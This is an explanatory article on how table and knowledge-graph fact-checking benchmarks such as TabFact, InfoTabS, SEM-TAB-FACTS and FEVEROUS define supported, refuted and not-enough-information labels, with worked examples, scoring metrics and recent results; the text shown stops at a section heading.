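# Fact, non-fact and not-enough-information labels in table and knowledge-graph fact-checking benchmarks

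## Claims, evidence and labels in table and knowledge-graph fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses a computer to judge whether a sentence is true, given a source of information. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples whose answers people have already worked out. The best-known early benchmarks used running text as the source. A newer group uses structured data: tables, the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles, lists, and knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts.

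Each example in a table or knowledge-graph fact-checking benchmark has a claim, evidence and a gold label. The claim is the sentence or yes-or-no question that the model has to judge. The evidence is the table, list, sentences or graph facts that the model judges it against. The gold label is the answer that the dataset counts as correct. Every dataset has the labels supported, for claims that the evidence shows to be true, and refuted, for claims that it shows to be false. Some datasets add a third label, not enough information (NEI), for claims that the evidence doesn't show to be either true or false. A scheme with only the first two labels is called two-way, and one with all three is called three-way.

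An invented example will serve throughout. The evidence is a table with the caption "Bridges of the town":

| Name | Year opened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1931 | 410 m |
| Mill | 1958 | 275 m |
| Harbour | 1990 | |

Five claims go with it:

1. Mill opened in 1958.
2. North is shorter than Mill.
3. Harbour is longer than North.
4. The town has three bridges.
5. Harbour was designed by a woman.

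The claim about Mill's opening year is supported, and the claim that North is shorter than Mill is refuted, because North's length is 410 and Mill's is 275. People are unlikely to dispute either label. The other three claims need more care, and datasets label cases like them differently.

### What the evidence looks like

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses about 16,000 tables from Wikipedia, excluding any that were very large or had an awkward layout. One example table lists five congressional races in California, with columns for the district, incumbent, party, result and candidates. The table supports the claim that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton both won re-election. It refutes the same claim about Moss and George Paul Miller, because Miller lost his renomination.

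An infobox is a small panel of key facts beside a Wikipedia article. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *INFOTABS*, treat it as a set of keys and values. Their box for the sport of dressage has the key "Mixed gender" with the value "Yes". The box doesn't say in a sentence that men and women both compete, but a reader who knows what the key means can infer it. Scientific tables are harder still. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, built the dataset SEM-TAB-FACTS from journal articles, where column and row headers often nest inside one another.

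In all these datasets, the right table comes with the claim. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) call that setting unrealistic. In their dataset, *FEVEROUS*, the model must search Wikipedia for evidence, which may be one or more sentences, table cells or a combination. They treat a list as a special kind of table, with each item as a cell.

A knowledge graph stores triples rather than rows and columns. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Physics), an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023). *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) contains claims to be checked against DBpedia, a graph of about 100 million triples drawn from Wikipedia. One triple, (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft), is enough to support the claim that Meyer Werft built the ship AIDAstella.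 The claim that "a company in Papenburg" built it needs two triples, one linking the ship to its builder and one linking the builder to Papenburg.

As a graph, the bridge table becomes five triples, three for the opening years and two for the lengths of North and Mill. A reader of the table can see that Harbour's length is missing, but the graph has no triple for it, just as it has none for the designer of any bridge. Blank cells can also disappear when researchers turn tables into text for a language model. Gupta and colleagues used a template that turned each row into a sentence, such as "The equipment of Dressage are horse, horse tack", and a template like that has no obvious way to handle an empty cell.

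### Where the three labels come from

The labels predate fact-checking benchmarks and come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). From 2005, the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of public competitions, asked systems to answer yes or no to whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A "no" could mean either that the premise contradicts the hypothesis or that it has no bearing on it.

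The organisers piloted a three-way decision in 2007 and moved it into the main task in 2008. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues define the labels in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. A pair is labelled entailment if a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true, contradiction if the premise contradicts the hypothesis, and unknown if the premise leaves the truth of the hypothesis open. For example, a report that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp leaves it unknown whether four boy scouts died. Half of the 1,000 pairs were entailments, 35 per cent unknown and 15 per cent contradictions. According to NIST's *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track*, the change was meant to push systems towards finer distinctions, since a hypothesis that a text leaves unknown is different from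 one that the text shows to be false.

The 2008 challenge kept a two-way task alongside the three-way one, in which "no entailment" meant contradiction or unknown. A negative label in that task may therefore mean only that the premise gave too little information to decide. TabFact also has two labels, but Chen and colleagues left neutral claims out of the dataset, so its negative label is supposed to mean that the table shows the claim to be false. Merging unknown pairs into the negative label, as Giampiccolo and colleagues did, can raise a score but not lower it, because an answer that was right under three labels is still right under two. The best three-way run of 2008 rose from 68.5 to 72.0 per cent when the organisers rescored it with two labels.

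Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, applied the three-way scheme to 570,152 pairs and named its labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. They showed crowd workers a photograph's caption without the photograph and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were, in that order, that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

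Tying both sentences to one photograph was a way to avoid an old difficulty. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they may describe different events, but you can't tell which from the sentences alone. Annotators had already struggled to separate contradiction from neutral in 2008, when some of the pairs the organisers discarded were ones on which annotators could not agree whether the premise contradicted the hypothesis or just didn't settle whether it was true.

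*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) brought the scheme into large-scale fact-checking, under the names Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping a name. Annotators then labelled the claims without seeing the source sentence. The evidence was the introductory sections of Wikipedia as a whole, rather than one given premise, and NotEnoughInfo was for claims that nothing in those sections could support or refute.

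Thorne and colleagues asked their annotators to be cautious about refuting claims. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label was NotEnoughInfo. (FEVEROUS later labelled the same claim as refuted by the same sentence.) Thorne and colleagues do count the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai as refuted by a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. Neither sentence denies its claim outright, but the second contradicts its claim once the reader applies the background knowledge that an island lies in only one place.

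### A label belongs to the claim and its evidence together

The label "not enough information" (NEI) describes the relation between a claim and the evidence, not the claim alone. Suppose that a surveyor measures the Harbour bridge at 620 m. The claim that Harbour is longer than North is then true, but its correct label against the table with the blank cell is still NEI. With the claim and the bridge unchanged, the label becomes "supported" if someone enters 620 m in the cell and "refuted" if they enter 300 m by mistake.

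*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) writes an example as $(c, E, y)$, where $c$ is a claim, $E$ is an evidence set and $y$ is a label, and treats NEI as a property of $(c, E)$. The other two labels are also properties of $(c, E)$, as TabFact's Californian table shows. Its party column lists Jerome R. Waldie and John J. McFall as Republicans, though the candidates column marks both with a "(d)" for Democrat. TabFact labels the claim that three of the incumbents are Democrats as supported, which is correct according to the party column, whatever the two men's actual party.

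In FEVER and FEVEROUS, the gold label relates the claim to everything in the permitted part of Wikipedia, but a model predicts a label from only the few sentences or cells it retrieves. If retrieval fails, that evidence may be insufficient even though the claim's gold label is supported. NEI would then be a sensible answer given the retrieved evidence, but it would not match the gold label.

### Closed-world and open-world readings

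Whether the table supports the claim "The town has three bridges" depends on how a reader interprets the absence of other bridges from it. This looks like the easiest of the five claims because anyone can count the rows, but the table would look the same if the town had a fourth bridge that nobody had entered.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave names to the two possible attitudes. Under the closed-world assumption, if a positive fact does not follow from the database, its negation counts as true. Reiter's example is an airline database: if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption only what follows from the database counts, and everything else stays unknown. For fact-checking, the closed-world reading takes what the evidence does not state to be false,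 and the open-world reading takes it to be unknown. Applied strictly to the bridge table, they give these labels:

| Claim | Open-world reading | Closed-world reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mill opened in 1958 | supported | supported |
| North is shorter than Mill | refuted | refuted |
| Harbour is longer than North | NEI | refuted |
| The town has three bridges | NEI | supported |
| Harbour was designed by a woman | NEI | refuted |

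On the open-world reading, the table supports only the weaker claim that the town has at least three bridges. The closed-world column cannot contain NEI because, as Reiter points out, the closed-world assumption leaves no gaps in what one knows. A dataset can therefore have a third label only if its evidence is read as open in at least some respects.

Neither reading works well when applied without exception. Razniewski and colleagues use a sample database that lists Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A closed-world reader would conclude that she never won the Chemistry prize. The closed-world reading can also lead to contradictions. Harbour's length is blank, so "Harbour is longer than North", "Harbour is shorter than North" and "Harbour and North are equally long" are all judged false, although one of them must be true. Reiter describes the general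 problem. If a database contains "A or B" but does not establish which is true, both are false under the closed-world assumption.

The open-world reading has the opposite fault. Razniewski and colleagues observe that it never permits the answer "no", because positive facts alone cannot rule anything out. Even the claim that North is shorter than Mill can be refuted only by adding a premise from outside the table, that a bridge has one length. Lengths and birthplaces take a single value, while citizenships and awards may take several. The Kauai and Shakira examples differ in the same way.

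In practice, people mix the two assumptions. Most readers would probably treat the rows of the bridge table as complete but not guess at the blank cell or the designer. Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's list of its own employees and note that most web-scale knowledge graphs use the open-world assumption. Careful wording can make the choice unnecessary. One crowd-written claim in SEM-TAB-FACTS is about the number of countries "in the given table", so what the table leaves out doesn't matter.

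### The datasets side by side

The main datasets differ in their evidence, in the names of their labels and, most of all, in how many not-enough-information (NEI) claims they contain. FEVER, which uses text as evidence, is in the table for comparison. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced a later benchmark, StructFact, in *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models*. They assembled it largely from earlier datasets and rewrote the claims as yes-or-no questions.

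| Dataset | Source | Evidence | Label names | Supported / refuted / NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Thorne and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences | Supported, Refuted, NotEnoughInfo | 93,367 / 43,107 / 48,971 |
| TabFact | Chen and colleagues | Wikipedia tables | Entailed, Refuted | 63,723 / 54,131 / none |
| InfoTabS | Gupta and colleagues | Wikipedia infoboxes | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 23,738 in all, in near-equal thirds |
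| SEM-TAB-FACTS | Wang and colleagues | tables in scientific articles | supported, refuted, unknown | 3,342 / 2,149 / 224 |
| FEVEROUS | Aly and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences, tables and lists | Supports, Refutes, Not Enough Info | 49,115 / 33,669 / 4,242 |
| FactKG | Kim and colleagues | DBpedia triples | Supported, Refuted | 108,674 in all / no NEI |
| StructFact | Huang and colleagues | tables, lists and sentences | Yes, No, Not Sure Enough | 5,199 / 2,881 / 260 |

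TabFact is usually said to have 118,275 claims, about 400 more than its row in the table adds up to, because Chen and colleagues dropped some claims about abnormal tables when they split the data. The SEM-TAB-FACTS row covers only the claims that people wrote or corrected. Wang and colleagues also generated 179,345 training claims from templates, none of them unknown. All 224 unknown claims are in the development and test sets, so NEI makes up 4 per cent of the row but 20 per cent of the test set.

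NEI accounts for a third of the labels in InfoTabS, 26 per cent in FEVER, 5 per cent in FEVEROUS and 3 per cent in StructFact. Huang and colleagues also call their labels Fact, Non-fact and NEI, names that had appeared a year earlier in *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (2023), a benchmark whose structured-data part consists of 3,944 claims from FEVEROUS. *DARE* (2026), which presents a method for checking claims against knowledge graphs, still defines the task as a two-way choice between supported and refuted.

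### How benchmarks score a model

A confusion matrix sets the gold labels against the labels that a model gave. Here is an invented one for 100 claims.

| Gold label | Model: supported | Model: refuted | Model: NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 54 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Refuted | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| NEI | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 20 | 8 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of claims on the diagonal, where the two labels match. Here it is (54 + 16 + 4) / 100, or 74 per cent. TabFact and FactKG report accuracy. FEVER does too, but a supported or refuted answer counts only if the model also returns the right sentences. The first FEVER system scored 31.87 per cent with this condition and 50.91 per cent without it.

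The remaining measures start from one label at a time. For a label $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the model's $k$ answers that are right, and recall $R_k$ is the share of the claims with gold label $k$ that the model finds. The per-class F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}$$

For NEI in the matrix, precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/10 = 0.40 and F1 is 0.44. The same sums give an F1 of 0.82 for supported and 0.64 for refuted. To get a single figure one averages them, and there are two common ways to do it. With $K$ labels, and $N_k$ of the $N$ claims having gold label $k$,

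$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k \qquad\qquad \text{weighted F1} = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N} F_k$$

Macro-F1 counts every label equally and is 0.63 here. Weighted F1 counts each label in proportion to its frequency and is 0.73, because the low NEI score gets a tenth of the weight instead of a third. Qiu and colleagues report macro-F1 and the F1 for NEI alone, and Huang and colleagues give accuracy and weighted F1 as their main results. Wang and colleagues use micro-F1, which pools the counts for all labels before computing precision and recall. When a system gives every claim exactly one label, micro-F1 over all labels equals accuracy.

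A score should also be compared with a baseline. The majority baseline is the score of a system that always gives the most frequent label. In the invented matrix, that system gets an accuracy of 60 per cent, a weighted F1 of 0.45 and a macro-F1 of 0.25. The claim-only baseline is the score of a model that never sees the evidence, so it measures how well a model can predict the labels from the wording of the claims or from what it learned in training. On FactKG, the majority baseline is 51.35 per cent. Kim and colleagues got 65.20 per cent with BERT, a 2018 language model, using only the claims, and 77.65 per cent with a system that also used the graph.

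Kappa measures something else, how well human annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still coincide some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose that the matrix compared two annotators instead of a model and a gold label. Then $p_o$ is 0.74. The chance that both would say "supported" is 0.60 × 0.72, and adding the corresponding products for the other two labels gives a $p_e$ of 0.50. Kappa is 0.24 / 0.50, or 0.48. This version, for two annotators, is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by averaging over pairs of annotators and working out chance agreement from the pooled frequencies of the labels.

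Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for TabFact, and Thorne and colleagues report 0.68 for FEVER. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because chance agreement is higher with two labels than with three. If the claims in the agreement samples had the same mix of labels as the full datasets, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 88 per cent for TabFact and 80 per cent for FEVER. Bowman and colleagues calculated kappa for each label separately and found that their annotators agreed less on neutral (0.60) than on contradiction (0.77) or entailment (0.72). Chen and colleagues gave low agreement on neutral claims as their reason for leaving them out of TabFact.

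## Supported or refuted: the two-label scheme of TabFact

None of TabFact's 118,275 claims is labeled NEI. Many claims can't be settled from a table alone, as with the bridge table, but Chen and colleagues told their workers not to write such claims and then paid workers to remove any that were written anyway. The meaning of the two labels depends on how well that procedure worked.

### How workers produced the claims

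Chen and colleagues began with about 18,000 tables, each with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns, and kept 16,573 of them in the dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote claims that the tables support, using two channels. In the simple channel, they earned $0.45 for five claims, each about a single row and close to the wording of the cells. In the complex channel, they earned $0.75 for five claims that drew on several rows, for instance through a count, a comparison or an average, or that rephrased the cells. Under the instructions, workers given a table of reality show contestants could write that there are three male winners, but not that one named contestant is male, which was considered trivial. Including the refuted versions, there are 50,244 claims from the simple channel and 68,031 from the complex channel.

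Workers wrote each refuted claim by changing a supported one until the table contradicted it, keeping its style and length. They could not simply insert "not" or "never", because a model might then learn to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contained a negation. The instructions illustrate this with the contestant Ashli Robson, who leaves in episode 4 according to the table.

| Rewritten claim | Verdict in the instructions |
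|---|---|
| Robson survived from episode 1 to episode 5 | good |
| Robson was not the only one to leave in episode 4 | good |
| Robson did not leave in episode 4 | bad: only adds "not" |
| Robson was born in Mexico | bad: irrelevant |
| A contestant was the most popular player | bad: not verifiable |

In a three-way dataset, the last two rewrites would be perfectly good NEI examples.

Quality control came in two rounds. During collection, Chen and colleagues checked one random claim from each batch of five and accepted or rejected the whole batch accordingly. Afterwards they paid workers $0.05 a claim to decide whether to reject it. A claim had to be free of typos and vague words, and the table had to support or contradict it explicitly, with "no middle ground". This second round removed about 18 per cent of the supported claims and 27 per cent of the refuted ones, or roughly 14,000 and 20,000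 claims, working back from the final counts. Chen and colleagues don't break the rejections down by reason, so it is impossible to tell how many claims were undecidable and how many had typos or vague wording. The higher rejection rate for refuted claims is consistent with careless rewriting often producing claims that the table neither supports nor contradicts.

Chen and colleagues calculated their kappa of 0.75 from 1,000 of the finished claims, giving each one to five workers. That is a good figure, but the workers could choose only between "entailed" and "refuted", and the claims had already passed the filter. The kappa therefore measures only how well people agree on the answer when they have to assume that the table contains one, not how well they agree on whether it does.

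### Why there is no neutral label

Chen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out a neutral label because agreement on neutral claims was low and people easily confuse neutral with refuted. They give no figure for the agreement.

Two workers can read a table correctly and still disagree about whether a claim is neutral or refuted. Suppose they judge the claim "Harbour was designed by a woman" against the bridge table. One takes the open-world reading and calls the claim neutral because the table has no column for designers. The other takes the closed-world reading and calls it refuted because nothing in the table supports it. Studying the table more carefully won't settle the disagreement, but a written rule could. InfoTabS, SEM-TAB-FACTS and FEVEROUS keep both labels and so need such a rule, but Chen and colleagues chose to remove such claims from TabFact instead.

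### What a label of 0 means

Chen and colleagues define an example as a triple $(T, S, L)$ of a table, a claim and a label. The label is 1 if the table entails the claim and 0 otherwise:

$$L(T,S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \text{ entails } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A consistent table may entail $S$, entail its negation $\neg S$, or entail neither, and "otherwise" covers both of the last two cases, so both get a 0. Read literally, 0 means "not entailed", like the "no" of the early textual entailment challenges. Yet Chen and colleagues call claims labelled 0 refuted, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for TabFact*, which documents the copy that many researchers download, also names label 0 "refuted".

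One can test whether the two meanings coincide by labelling a claim and its negation. If the table settles the matter, it entails exactly one of them, so

$$L(T,S) + L(T,\neg S) = 1$$

The sum is 1 for "North is shorter than Mill". It is 0 for "Harbour is longer than North", because Harbour's length is blank and the table entails neither the claim nor its negation. If a label of 0 meant "refuted", the table would refute both the claim and its negation, which no consistent table can do.

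The filter is supposed to remove every claim for which the sum is 0. To the extent that it succeeded, "not entailed" and "refuted" apply to the same claims in TabFact. This match depends on the filtering, because the definition doesn't guarantee it. When someone applies a TabFact-trained model to unfiltered claims, the two labels may no longer match, and the model's training data will have included no undecidable claims.

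Recent papers rely on both meanings. *TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) instructs its model to answer "false" if the evidence contradicts the claim or cannot verify it, which is the formal definition. *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs the stronger meaning. Its system checks a claim both as written and in a reversed form, and derives an answer to the original from each. Inferring that the original is true because the reversed claim is false is valid only if the table contains enough information to decide the claim. One of the prompts therefore states that the table contains sufficient information and forbids the model to abstain. Another prompt allows the verdict "unclear" for an insufficient table, but the published decision procedure uses only "support" and "contradict".

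### The Latent Program Algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested two systems of their own. Table-BERT turns the table into sentences and passes them to BERT with the claim. The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) turns the claim into a short program and runs it on the table. LPA shows most clearly how the task depends on having two labels.

LPA has about 50 functions to build programs from, such as count, max, filter and greater. Take the claim that three of the incumbents in the Californian election table are Democrats. A correct program for it works like this:

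1. Link "Democrats" to the value "democratic" in the party column, and keep "three" as the number 3.
2. Filter the table for rows with that value, which leaves Moss, Burton and Miller.
3. Count the remaining rows, which gives 3.
4. Test whether the count equals the number in the claim, which gives "true".

LPA finds this program by searching through combinations of functions. It keeps only programs that use everything linked in the claim and end in a true-or-false value, rather than a number, a piece of text or a smaller table. A second model then learns to rank the remaining programs. Since no one has marked the correct programs, the training counts a program as good if its output matches the gold label and as bad if it doesn't.

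This works with two labels because "true" matches 1 and "false" matches 0. A third label would have no output to match, since none of the functions returns "cannot tell". For "Harbour is longer than North", a program would look up Harbour's length, find nothing, and pass that empty result to a function that expects two numbers and returns true or false.

The result then depends on how the functions handle missing values. Chen and colleagues wrote them with Pandas, a Python library in which checking whether a missing number is greater than 410 gives "false", and so does checking whether it is less. A program that kept this default would label both "Harbour is longer than North" and "Harbour is shorter than North" as refuted. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, gives such comparisons a third truth value, unknown.

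LPA does have a function called "None", which tests whether a cell contains something like "None", "No", "-" or "No information provided". If the length cell for Harbour held a dash, a program could use this function to confirm a claim that the table gives no length for Harbour, but the result would again be true or false. The function also doesn't distinguish a "No" that is an answer, as in a column headed "Mixed gender", from a dash, which often means that nobody filled in the cell.

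A two-way output also makes it easy to be right by accident. Chen and colleagues checked 100 claims by hand. LPA had linked the words to the table correctly for 58 per cent of them, and where it had, the search found the correct program 51 per cent of the time. A correct program was therefore available for only about 30 per cent of claims, yet the system's accuracy was 65 per cent. Suppose that it answered those 30 per cent correctly and tossed a coin for the rest:

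$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The exact match is partly coincidence, since the ranking model won't always pick the correct program when one exists. But Chen and colleagues also conclude that LPA often predicts the right label for the wrong reason. With three equally frequent labels, the same calculation would give 53 per cent.

### Counts, superlatives and complete tables

Counts and superlatives are the most frequent of the more advanced operations in the complex channel. Claims of both kinds often need a complete table, as "The town has three bridges" does. Other claims about the bridges show which kinds are affected:

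| Claim | Label if the table lists every bridge | Label if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| The town has at least two bridges | supported | supported |
| The town has two bridges | refuted | refuted |
| The town has four bridges | refuted | NEI |
| Harbour is the newest bridge | supported | NEI |
| Mill is the newest bridge | refuted | refuted |
| No bridge opened before 1931 | supported | NEI |

An extra row cannot falsify "at least two" or make Mill newer than Harbour, but it can falsify any claim whose support depends on all of the table's rows. "Harbour is the newest bridge" means that every bridge $y$ satisfies $\text{year}(y) \le \text{year}(\text{Harbour})$, so a single missing bridge from 2005 would make it false. For exact counts, the table must be complete both to support the right number and to refute a number that is too high.

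TabFact labels a claim using only the rows in its table, even when the table is incomplete. Chen and colleagues label the claim about three Democratic incumbents as supported, although their printed table lists only districts 3, 5, 8, 14 and 15. California evidently had at least ten more districts, and the table gives no party for their incumbents. The claim is therefore true of the table but undecided for California as a whole. Likewise, the approved rewrite that Robson "was not the only one to leave in episode 4" is refuted only if the table lists every contestant.

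Supporting a claim that contains "only" requires the complete list, though one counterexample is enough to refute it. Pan and colleagues examine the claim that after 2000 only Brazil and England contributed one player to the Utah Jazz, a basketball team. Their table runs from Rick Adelman to Anthony Avent, so it seems to cover only surnames beginning with A. It includes Carlos Arroyo of Puerto Rico, which refutes the claim. If the table omitted Arroyo and its one American who played after 2000, the claim would count as supported under TabFact's way of reading tables, based only on players whose surnames begin with A.

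This fits poorly with the rule that the table alone must decide each claim, "without requiring the additional knowledge", because the assumption that a table is complete is itself additional knowledge. The rule makes sense if every claim implicitly includes "in this table", and the workers evidently read claims that way. But they didn't extend the assumption to columns. Under a strict closed-world reading, the claim that Robson was born in Mexico would be refuted because the table contains no such fact, whereas the instructions exclude it as irrelevant. TabFact therefore treats its tables as closed with respect to rows and open with respect to columns, and leaves out claims that would need a missing column.

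### What two labels gain and what they cost

The best argument for the scheme is that its gold labels are fairly clean. If people can't agree on when a claim is neutral, a neutral label mostly measures whether a model shares the annotators' habits. Two labels and decidable claims also make it possible to check an answer by running code, and Chen and colleagues released about 1,400 hand-written programs for this. Researchers still use code for the task. *ProgramTab* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write Python to clean the table and SQL to extract the relevant facts before it answers.

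Two labels are also easier to balance, and the rewriting helped to keep clues out of the wording. Without seeing the tables, BERT got 50.5 per cent on the test set, little better than chance. In *GLEAN*, Wang (2026) trained a classifier only on surface features, such as the table's size, its word overlap with the claim and the presence of words like "not" and "most". It reached 51.7 per cent on 10,000 test claims, of which 50.3 per cent were supported. On FactKG, by comparison, BERT got 65 per cent from the claims alone.

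Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the 65 per cent that the 2019 systems reached is only 30 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score. This baseline is easy to overlook when papers combine datasets. *Multimodal Tabular Reasoning with Privileged Structured Information* (2025) includes TabFact and the three-way InfoTabS in one average, although guessing earns 50 per cent on TabFact and 33 per cent on InfoTabS.

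A more serious problem is that TabFact cannot show whether a model can detect that its evidence is insufficient. Lacking the evidence can even raise a model's score. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, the system first had to find the right table among 1,695. A standard search method ranked the right table first for only 51.9 per cent of the claims, but the final answers were 72.1 per cent accurate. Accuracy on supported claims was only 48.9 per cent. If half of the claims were supported, the model must have got about 95 per cent of the refuted ones right, often without the table that refutes them. Its instructions were to answer "false" when it could not verify a claim, and that answer is correct for any refuted claim, whatever table the system retrieved. Tian and colleagues therefore concentrate on overall accuracy and accuracy on supported claims. A user gets the same answer whether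 the claim is false or the system failed to find the table.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When TabFact came out, the best systems scored about 65 per cent on the full test set. Chen and colleagues measured human accuracy at 92.1 per cent, using the majority vote of five workers on a smaller set of about 2,000 claims. Language models have since exceeded that score. Pan and colleagues report 96.7 per cent for a version of CRAFT that uses GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 94.7 per cent for the same model with a plain prompt.

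Results on TabFact are hard to compare across papers because they use different parts of the test data. Some use the full test set of 12,779 claims, while others use its complex part or the small set made for the human evaluation. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), which compares ways of tuning prompts automatically, uses the complex part for its main experiments.

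| Source | System | Accuracy (%) | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | CRAFT with Chain-of-Table, GPT-5-mini | 96.7 | split not stated |
| Pan and colleagues | standard CRAFT, GPT-5-mini | 96.2 | split not stated |
| Pan and colleagues | plain prompt, GPT-5-mini | 94.7 | split not stated |
| Guo and colleagues | ProgramTab, GPT-4o-mini | 89.6 | small test set, 2,024 |
| *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization* | step-by-step reasoning with a tuned prompt, Qwen3-32B | 86.9 | complex test set, 8,609 |
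| Tian and colleagues | TableSeek, Qwen3-30B, must find the table first | 76.4 | 1,000 from the full test set |

The choice of split can affect a score more than the choice of method. In 2019, one version of Table-BERT scored 79.1 per cent on the simple claims, 58.2 on the complex ones, 65.1 on the full test set and 68.1 on the small one. Some papers use non-standard test sets. *Evolving from Lessons* (2026) reports an average of 80.56 per cent on TabFact-ow, a variant that sorts claims by the operation they require, and *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates on 200 items per dataset. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 2.1 percentage points on 200 claims, 0.7 on the 2,024 claims of the small test set and 0.3 on the full test set.

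The top scores are now too close together to show much about which methods are better. Pan and colleagues also ran Table-Critic, a 2025 system in which a model criticises and revises its own steps, and got 95.5 per cent with GPT-5-mini. The older Chain-of-Table, which works through a table in a series of smaller tables, got 96.0. If they used the small test set, the half-point gap between the two versions of CRAFT is about ten claims. The method makes more difference with weaker models. CRAFT raised Llama 3.3 70B from 83.4 per cent to 94.1.

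Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini have appeared since, so 96.7 per cent is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. How much higher they can score depends on the gold labels. The majority of five workers disagreed with those labels on almost 8 per cent of the small test set. Some of these disagreements will be the workers' mistakes, but others may be errors in the labels, which a better model cannot fix.

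## What not enough information means in InfoTabS, SEM-TAB-FACTS and FEVEROUS

TabFact excludes undecidable claims, partly because people confused them with refuted ones. InfoTabS, SEM-TAB-FACTS and FEVEROUS include such claims, but give different instructions for when to choose "not enough information" (NEI), so a claim that is NEI in one dataset can be refuted in another.

### Three definitions

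In InfoTabS, the person who writes a claim also decides its gold label, which stands even if later readers disagree with it. Gupta and colleagues showed workers an infobox and asked each of them for three sentences: one that was true according to the box, one that was false and one that "may or may not be true". The labels therefore come in near-equal thirds. Workers had to avoid facts that few people know and names of people or places that weren't in the box.

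One infobox in InfoTabS describes the Canadian city of Kamloops, with rows for its elected council, its mayor, Ken Christian, and its member of parliament, Cathy McLeod. The box supports the claim that Kamloops has a democratic structure and refutes the claim that a president rules it. The claim that McLeod will most likely replace Christian if he resigns as mayor is neutral. Opinions also count as neutral, such as the claim that Chennai is a very good city. Claim writers for SEM-TAB-FACTS and FEVEROUS were told to avoid subjective language.

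In SEM-TAB-FACTS, Wang and colleagues call a statement unknown if nobody can determine from the table whether it is true. Their crowd workers wrote only supported and refuted statements. Three of the researchers labelled the development and test sets, the only ones with unknown statements. They marked the cells that showed whether each statement was true, and marked none if the statement was ambiguous or unrelated to the table. Cells counted as sufficient evidence if a person could "reasonably determine" the answer with the rest of the table blurred out.

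Aly and colleagues gave each FEVEROUS claim to a second annotator, who searched Wikipedia without knowing what label the writer had in mind. The annotator labelled the claim NEI if the search didn't turn up enough evidence to support or refute it. Annotators still had to highlight the most relevant evidence for NEI claims, unless they found nothing relevant. Thorne and colleagues did not require this in FEVER. Aly and colleagues did because they wanted all three labels to be equally hard to predict, and a model could otherwise learn that claims without evidence are NEI.

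FEVEROUS claims are long, averaging about 25 words. A claim is supported only if there is evidence for every part, but evidence against one part is enough to refute it. One invented example in the guidelines, divided into five facts, is the claim that the scientist Mary Lamb owned five sheep with black fleece but didn't use them in her experiments. If Wikipedia confirmed four of the facts and had nothing on the fifth, the claim would be NEI. If it contradicted the fifth, the claim would be refuted, even if Wikipedia had nothing on the other four.

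| | InfoTabS | SEM-TAB-FACTS | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to consider | one infobox | one scientific table | nearly all of Wikipedia |
| Who decides the label | the claim's writer | the dataset's authors, in the development and test sets | a second annotator |
| When a claim is NEI | it may or may not be true, given the box | the table can't settle it | the search finds too little to settle it |
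| Evidence marked for NEI claims | none | none | the most relevant found |

### Reading a table and judging a search

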